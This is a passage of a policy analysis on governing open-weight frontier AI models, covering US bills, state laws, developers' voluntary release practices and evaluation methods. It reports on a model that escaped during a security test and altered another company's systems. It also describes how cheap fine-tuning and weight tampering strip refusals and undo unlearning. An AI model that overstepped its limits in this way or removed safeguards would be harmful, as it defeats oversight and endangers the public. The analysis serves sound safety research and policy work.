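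His best example is Meta, which disclosed in August that a contractor's mistake had let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, deciding to publish them would exempt the new model from the review, even though Meta could not withdraw it if it had the same fault.

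MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. To the objection that people can strip safeguards from open models, he replies that fine-tuning and distillation can remove them from closed models too. That is true, but a closed developer runs its own fine-tuning service and can refuse a job or close an account. He also wants to ban models that fail the review and have hosts and cloud companies enforce the ban, which is a much bigger step than including open models in a voluntary scheme.

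He describes the framework as voluntary in name only, because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or some other measure. Closed developers have reason to take that threat seriously, since in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA. In the participation condition, this threat raises *F*, the penalty a developer expects if it stays out. An exempt open-weight developer faces no such penalty under this scheme, and the government could not suspend its published models anyway.

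### Bills in Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. The proposals differ in who would test models and what would happen to one that failed. Published accounts mostly do not specify whether the proposals would cover open weights.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, issued a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after the June order. It would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, written CAISI into law with $100m a year, and barred states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A summary from Trahan's office, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, lists "model weight" and "substantial modification" among the draft's defined terms, so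 the drafters had at least considered what happens when a model changes.

The draft's main definitions largely follow those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An open-weight developer would therefore probably be covered if it trained a large enough model and earned enough revenue. Penalties could reach $1m a day.

Trahan and Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the summer. In November Trahan was reworking it to override only less strict state laws, and she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes other additions on incident reporting and on AI systems that help build new models, but none specific to open weights.

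A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would let developers ask the government to evaluate their systems for national security risks. The June text (House Science Committee, 2026) limits this to entities not located in a "foreign adversary", a term that covers China in American law, so Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai could not take part.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters and notes that the negotiators had published no text. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American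 companies that have them. If the final definition followed that list, it would exclude an open model a few months behind those companies' models, but it is unclear whether it would cover Google's or OpenAI's own open models.

In mid-October, Politico reported on a draft bill on independent evaluators that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. No member of Congress had introduced it yet. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

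The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1bn in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report, adds that developers would need a strong security programme. Neither this report nor CNA's mentions open weights.

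If the draft did cover them, the "imminent" test could be hard to meet. A closed model that is already helping with an attack poses an imminent risk, and a judge can have it switched off. With an open model, the judge would need to act before publication, when the danger may depend on what an unknown person does with the model months later. That misuse may be foreseeable but not imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

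The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review mandatory. A developer would have to let the NSA examine each covered model, and explain how it had trained the model, tested it for safety and planned to deploy it. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities useful for serious cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed the deadline.

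These terms come from a report by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, which does not make clear whether "covered foundation models" include open ones. A delay of up to 60 days would work reasonably well for an open-weight developer, because all the work happens before the upload. Reviews after "substantial modifications" would be harder to apply, because the developer may not know that someone has modified its model, and whoever modified it may be unaware of the law.

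(Gottheimer has also proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which would restrict buyers rather than require developers to test anything.)

The November elections make some of these proposals more likely to advance than others. Democrats won both chambers, according to Lau and colleagues, and bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could now chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent auditors to check that developers meet federal standards before they release covered models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan, which would apply to systems that could cause catastrophic harm. That criterion could naturally include open models, but whether it does will depend on how "covered model" is defined.

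### State laws and low-revenue developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, with no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open-weight release.

Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1m per violation. The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model, so it partly adopts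 the idea of marginal risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, follow much the same plan. The Future of Privacy Forum lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as common elements. New York developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California unless people are in immediate danger. All three states use computing power to define covered models, as the consultancy ML Strategies points out, while the federal order uses classified tests of ability. A model could therefore count as a frontier model under the federal order but not under California law.

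Many open models fall below the states' compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute that California requires. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. (This counts only the initial training. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal.)

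The revenue threshold matters for developers that do cross the compute threshold. Alibaba, Meta and Google are far above $500m because revenue from their other businesses counts, but start-ups may fall below it. Z.ai's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan ($43m), according to its listing prospectus, less than a tenth of the threshold. A start-up with that revenue and a large enough model would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it would not need a risk framework and would face no civil penalty under the law.

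Revenue is a rough guide to how many people use a closed developer's models, but not an open-weight developer's, because people can download an open-weight model millions of times without paying. The revenue threshold protects small companies from costs they can't easily bear, which is a good reason to have one. But it also lets a developer with little revenue release a model as capable as Meta's while having fewer duties than Meta.

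The June draft in the House would have gone further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well as large ones. A start-up with revenue below the threshold for ordinary developers would have had none of the draft's duties for frontier developers. The draft's ban on state rules for frontier development could also have removed the start-up's duties in California.

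### What happened to SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and $100m of computing power. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500m in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

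Open-weight developers objected most to the bill's requirements for derivatives. Early versions would have made the original developer responsible, without a clear limit, for altered copies and required it to be able to shut a model down. After amendments, the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. A modifier that spent more than $10m and used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on fine-tuning would become the responsible developer. For a model trained with just over $10^{26}$ FLOP, this compute threshold is about 30% of the original compute, close to the third that the EU later chose.

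The amendments helped original developers only when a modification was expensive. Removing a model's refusals would cost far less than $10m, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over the altered copy. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care before release, not a guarantee. Opponents feared that no one could predict what a court would consider reasonable when the safeguards were so easy to remove.

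Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gave a different reason, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no general duty of care and doesn't make developers answer for derivatives. This removed the main objection from open-weight developers, but it left the question of who is responsible for an altered model to the ordinary law of negligence. (Two other California proposals, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern certification and AI auditors.)

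### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of each model. In its example, the law covers companies that spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. It might require them to disclose new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals or to appoint a chief risk officer.

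They think training compute is a poor measure of danger and will likely become a worse one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. Compute is also hard to count. If a developer trains on text another model generated, it's not obvious whether the compute used to generate that text should count. This matters for open models that learn from closed ones.

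Defining models by their dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one brings new duties. The June executive order partly avoids this problem by having the NSA run the tests, but developers still choose whether to ask for them.

A spending threshold would cover a start-up that spent $1bn of its investors' money and earned almost nothing, whereas a revenue threshold would not. It would also bring Google's small Gemma models under the company's general duties, although they are too small to meet any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to split their spending among subsidiaries, and think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law.

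An efficient developer that spends less than $1bn would still not be covered. The two authors admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and on regulating such models they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. This gap is serious for open weights because the leading open models are only months behind the closed ones in AISI's tests.

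Part of their argument also works less well for open models. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the company makes a mistake, rather than to drug makers, whose products don't change after they leave the factory. The bank comparison fits closed models, which the company keeps running and updating. Published weights are more like drugs, because nothing the company does later will alter the copies. That favours carefully checking each major open model before release, even if the company as a whole is also supervised.

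The table below gives the position in December 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

| Law, programme or proposal | Status | Position of open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ordinary general-purpose models | In force | Exempt from some duties if the licence is open and the model is free |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | In force | Covered |
| EU AI Act: modifiers | In force | Covered if they use more than about a third of the original compute |
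| US voluntary review | Framework unpublished | Reportedly exempt, perhaps only if American |
| June House draft | Discussion draft | Probably covered above the compute and revenue thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Unclear |
| H.R. 9363 | Committee text from June | Chinese developers excluded from voluntary evaluations; others unclear |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No text published as of September | Unclear |
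| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in October, not introduced | Unclear |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | Unclear |
| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with lighter duties if revenue is $500m or less |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Awaiting signature in June | Much as in California |
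| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Academic proposal | Covered if the company spends more than $1bn a year on AI research and development |

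## What have open-weight developers done without being compelled?

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. No law appears to have required the delay. Voluntary steps like this are some evidence of what developers will accept when they expect neither a subsidy for joining a scheme nor a penalty for staying out. They are weaker evidence of what developers would accept from a regulator, because a company that chooses its own precautions will tend to choose ones that burden it little.

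### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai planned to use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls while selected security partners tried it in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), it announced the delay in advance, which let outsiders check whether it kept its word. It did, and then published the weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use the model for.

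Most of the danger came from an earlier decision about training. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. In the model card, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts may be true, since practice at finding flaws could also have made the model better at exploiting them. Z.ai also had a respectable reason for the training, since software maintainers can fix the flaws a model finds. It claims that its models have found more than 2,400, including some in the Linux kernel.

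By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 is about as good as the best closed models at finding known flaws. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It is behind them at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4, but the two closed models scored 78.0 and 76.5.

The delay probably cost Z.ai very little. By 17 August, all of its coding subscriptions, which started at $18 a month, included GLM-5.3, according to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai was earning money from the model while it held back the weights. It may even have gained from the delay, because no other host could offer the model more cheaply until the weights were out.

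The effect of the delay is less clear. Any filters that Z.ai added to its own service would not be included in the released weights, and Axios notes that the company admitted it could not control what people did with the model after release. The model card lists many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. Two weeks is also short for an outside test. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released that model.

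OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these lasting restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones. A developer can't restrict access permanently and still release its weights, so the length of the delay before release and what happens during it matter a good deal.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

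Z.ai seems to have been less careful with GLM-5.2, released in June. The non-profit SaferAI gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays this result from TechCrunch, along with SaferAI's estimate that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

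An open-weight developer can still train its model to refuse and can filter requests on its own service, so open weights do not explain this result. These safeguards can reduce casual misuse, even if a determined user can remove or avoid them.

A model that attempts every harmful task may still fail at most of them. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, though it often completed an early stage. Refusals also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems because safeguards stopped American models from helping, so at least one customer had reason to prefer a model that refused less.

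### The framework Z.ai helped to write

Later in 2026, after the GLM-5.3 launch, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, often with no oversight |
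| Threat source | Who or what might cause harm | Novices, skilled developers and well-funded groups all get the same access |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a harm possible | Testers have to measure what an expert could get out of it after altering it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the model too |

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a release is too dangerous when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together exceed what society can absorb. They set the danger threshold lower for open models, because their developers can't screen or monitor users, but they don't say how much lower. They want developers to weigh these factors together rather than set a test for each, so two developers could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

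Another problem with the resilience dimension is that a model on Hugging Face reaches every society at once, and Tse and colleagues write that the same model may be acceptable in some societies but not in others. A developer that judged resilience by the best-defended countries would release far more than one that judged it by the worst-defended.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk would be acceptable even if someone maliciously altered the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and hosts and defenders have to limit the damage.

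Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of staged release, the approach for models in the yellow zone, but they do not say which zone it was in. By their standard, Z.ai should have published the weights without restriction only if it had concluded that a version stripped of its safeguards would be acceptably safe. Either evaluations or evidence that defenders had used the two weeks to fix their systems could have supported that conclusion, but Z.ai's model card includes neither.

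They also recommend more scrutiny for stronger models. An open model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it should get standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. GLM-5.3 slightly exceeds the two closed models on CyberGym but is well below them on ExploitBench, so whether it needs an audit could depend on the benchmark used.

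The framework does not bind Z.ai. Three Z.ai employees contributed to it, but it makes recommendations to developers in general, with no promise by Z.ai to follow them and no penalty for ignoring them. Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai brand, signed a pledge at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds for its models, but that pledge is also voluntary. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when someone alters a model and does harm with it. It proposes that hosts and modifiers set up their own safety processes, which would spread the work more widely, but a developer could adopt all of these proposals without accepting any liability.

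### Promises that outsiders can check

Some American developers have made more specific commitments. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers its closed and open models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, explains how the start-up tested its first open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The same month, Nvidia and more than a hundred other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share security tools, as Nvidia describes in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

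| Developer or group | What outsiders can check | Statements of aim |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, on GLM-5.3 | Whether it held back the weights for two weeks | To strengthen safety before release |
| Meta | Whether each frontier release has a report on its risks, and whether Meta updates the report when it opens a closed model | To give as much detail as possible |
| Thinking Machines | Whether four named organisations tested Inkling; whether it delivers the safety grants and fuller framework it promised | To choose the most open option that the evidence supports |
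| Open Secure AI Alliance | Which tools its members have published | To combine openness with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation |

Meta's commitments are the most detailed. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta promises to deploy it only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. For an open release, that should mean safeguards that still work after others alter the model. Meta's reports are supposed to explain the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. But Meta can redact them to protect trade secrets, and its own Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release.

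Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August and promised five days later to open its weights, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). The release will be a good test of whether Meta follows its own framework, under which it should update the model's risk report when it opens the weights. Patience also reports that Meta announced an independent board structure for model releases, which could be an important check if the board can overrule management.

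Meta's framework is only partly voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Meta's first version, from February 2025, came before that law. Thinking Machines may also have had legal duties. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives the model's size as 41 billion parameters used per token and its training data as 45 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is then

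$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

which is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a ninth of California's threshold.

Thinking Machines could easily have done less testing than it did. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might evade human control. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. However, the post doesn't include the scores behind these conclusions, and Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from an American developer. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it does not yet have a complete standard for releasing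 models, including what evidence should stop a release.

The two companies also measure risk against different baselines. Thinking Machines asked mainly whether Inkling added material risk to that of existing open models. Meta's framework covers catastrophes that nobody could currently cause without general-purpose AI. The gap between these baselines grows as models improve. Suppose ten successive releases each make attackers 5% more effective than the last, and each developer considers 5% immaterial. Every release passes a comparison with the one before, but together they make attackers about 63% more effective ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation and want developers to review their thresholds periodically. Measuring against Meta's baseline would reveal it, at least in principle.

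The Open Secure AI Alliance asks much less of its members. Its founding statement doesn't commit them to test a model before release or to hold back a dangerous one. They have published useful software, including tools for scanning models and controlling what AI agents may do. In August, members proposed a scheme for confidentially sharing reports of security incidents. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presents the scheme as a draft for comment, so nobody has to report anything yet. Thinking Machines and Mistral are on the founding list, but Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not.

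### What China's guidance asks for

Chinese developers also get advice from their own government. On 14 September 2026, Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's AI standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues say TC260 recommends that open-source developers work with the communities around their models on stronger rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses, and clarify who has which security obligations. They say version 2.0, from 2025, contained much the same advice, so the new version may not have changed much for these developers.

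The advice does not appear to have legal force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 "not a binding regulatory document", and Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* said the same of the original. But TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's most powerful internet regulator, and Carnegie thinks the framework could foreshadow standards or even regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without passing new laws. Chinese companies might therefore take the advice more seriously than its legal status suggests.

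Z.ai's licence suggests that the influence has limits. It published GLM-5.3 under a licence with no prohibited uses, almost a year after version 2.0 reportedly asked developers to specify some. (Z.ai may list prohibited uses elsewhere, such as in the terms for its own service.)

Chinese industry bodies have also promoted voluntary pledges. In July 2025, a state research academy led the launch of AI safety commitments, including one to prevent risks from frontier models. Wang (2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that the academy planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing, which could eventually give outsiders evidence to check.

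### Why developers take these steps

Fear of bans is the clearest motive for the Alliance. In its founding statement, it tells policymakers that "blanket restrictions" on open frontier models would weaken cyber defence, and the statement followed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other executives against over-regulating open models, as DIGIT reports. Nvidia also sells the chips that run many of these models. Meta may have had the same motive, since it made requests to Washington when it returned to open weights. The fear has some basis. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites a prediction that open models will be banned "before too long", though he thinks a ban would be a mistake.

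The evidence for pressure from home regulators is weaker. According to The Wire China, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in July 2026 to encourage open source and warned in the same speech about AI's rapid advance. A month later, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The delay is consistent with both parts of the speech, but the timing alone doesn't show that the speech caused it. Z.ai's licence also counts against the idea that the company was following official guidance closely.

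Reputation probably matters to all of these companies, but they can benefit from being known for powerful models as well as for safety. Z.ai published its hacking scores when it announced the delay, and saying that a model is too powerful to release immediately also advertises it. A company that mainly wanted to be trusted on safety would have more reason to publish its safety results. Thinking Machines, which named its outside testers, fits that description better.

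Commercial interest is the best explanation for these voluntary steps. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis, which appeals to customers who worry about losing access to American models. Thinking Machines sells a model-customisation service called Tinker, and it proposes hosted customisation as a stage between ordinary access and open weights. In both cases, releasing in stages lets the developer earn money before anyone else can host the model. A developer would show stronger evidence of concern about misuse if its own test results led it to cancel an open release it stood to profit from, and none of these companies has publicly reported doing so.

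## How should open models be evaluated, and who should pay?

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested the model on a set of biology questions, and the model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with such requests and to get better at biology, and the copy scored higher than human experts. Only the second score measures what a determined user could get out of the weights.

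In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of open models had mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the model refuses dangerous requests. That only covers the model as uploaded, while a worst-case evaluation like theirs also measures what an altered copy can do. Refusal tests are still worth running because many people use a model without altering it.

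An ordinary test also provides little information about derivatives. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), someone can remove a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, and nothing ensures that anyone evaluates the result before people use it. Nobody could test every derivative thoroughly, since Qwen alone has more than 150,000. Skilled testers can cover many of them at once by building the most dangerous version they can and testing it.

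### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They played this attacker in two fields, biology and hacking. They trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model noticeably less capable. They then trained the copies further in each field, with tools such as a web browser, and kept the altered models private.

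They compared the results with two baselines. One was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. (In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.) The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran further biology tests and found that the two models performed about equally. Even with extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

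The other baseline was the best open models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss outperformed each of them in biology on average, and it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 in SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

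The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the others. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was safe enough. SecureBio's involvement helps, but OpenAI, which wanted to release gpt-oss, ran most of the tests and set the standard.

OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which makes the result a more convincing estimate of the upper limit, but few outside evaluators have comparable methods. An evaluator with weaker methods would elicit less capability and might approve a model that a better-equipped attacker could make dangerous.

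Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release, though Thinking Machines has since reported one for its Inkling models. Özcan and colleagues note that, with minimal evaluation, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

### What testers miss if they only write prompts

Testing a model only with prompts can reveal dangerous behavior but can't rule it out, because there are far too many prompts to try. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should also test models under attacks that change the model itself, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect.

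One study tested versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the weights or the model's internal signals as it ran. Nine of the models had been trained in how to respond to harmful requests, mostly by refusing them. Another 65 had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget something, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon.

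The table gives results for the original model and three of the eight unlearning methods. The first three columns of figures show the share of multiple-choice biology questions the model answered correctly (guessing would give about 25%). The last column is a score out of ten for the quality of its ordinary conversation.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
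|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who used only prompts on the second model would have reported that it had almost no knowledge of the subject, but tampering restored nearly all of the original model's knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, but the resulting model had trouble writing fluently, so few developers would want to release it. Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Their tampering attacks also needed less computation than the strongest prompt attacks.

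The test used a small model, with eight billion parameters, and a model that answers multiple-choice questions well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory. But the gap between 28% and 66% is large enough to make it hard to trust any prompt-only test of what an open model has forgotten.

Test results also depend on who runs the attack. Casper and colleagues report that developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often say their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams test the same kinds of safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove even a safeguard that lasted for thousands of steps.

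"Worst-case" is a slightly misleading name, because no test finds the true worst case. Casper and colleagues say that trying every form of tampering would take too much computing, that a defence against one form can fail against another, and that the field has no standard procedure. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. An evaluator should at least state which of these it imitated and how much it spent, because a test with a $1m budget is weak evidence about an attacker with $10m.

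Evaluators should probably imitate a strong attacker, even if most misuse comes from people with little skill, because those people can download a model that a more skilled team has altered.

### How much testing is proportionate?

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that fit the risks of open weights, instead of practices designed mostly for closed models. It reviews 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four of the approaches the paper labels PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none.

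Proportionality can also mean, more generally, that an evaluation should produce meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this meaning to the EU's AI Act in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. The two meanings can conflict for an open model, because the first calls for tests that most developers now skip, while the second limits how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand.

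An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of testing should depend on the model. Say that publishing a model is worth $50m to its users, and that there is a 2% chance it would lead to $1bn of harm. A test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones, and a model that fails stays unpublished. Without the test, publishing is worth $50m minus $20m of expected harm, or $30m. With the test, 88.6% of such models get published and 0.4% are both dangerous and published, so the average value is

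$$0.886 \times \$50\text{m} - 0.004 \times \$1{,}000\text{m} = \$40.3\text{m}$$

The test is therefore worth up to $10.3m. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, publishing without the test is worth $49m. Using the test cuts that to about $44.8m because it blocks so many safe models, so it would do more harm than good even if it were free. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving models that fail a cheap first test a more careful one, instead of blocking them straight away.

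Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a regulator needs an observable proxy. Tse and colleagues use the model's distance from the closed frontier, but the size of that gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The two estimates cover different models and use different tests, but a developer near a cut-off would have good reason to argue for whichever measure put it further behind.

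Distance from the closed frontier can also be the wrong measure of an open model's risk. The altered gpt-oss was no better overall than a closed model that OpenAI considered acceptable, yet it was the strongest open model in biology on average, and an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring will compare it with other open models. When closed models improve suddenly, an open model falls further behind them without becoming any less dangerous. It would make more sense to give the heaviest tests to any model that might be the best open model in a dangerous field, or that shows a worrying ability in a cheap first test.

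An updated model may also need re-testing. CAISI scored the original DeepSeek R1 at 16.7 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and its May 2025 update at 35.5. Tse and colleagues propose that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method.

### What an evaluation costs

Running tests on a model is fairly cheap. At advertised rates, even a hundred long runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated networks would cost less than $10,000. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says a government evaluator's main difficulty is therefore paying for scarce experts, who can earn more at AI companies. The evaluator also needs secure computers for classified work.

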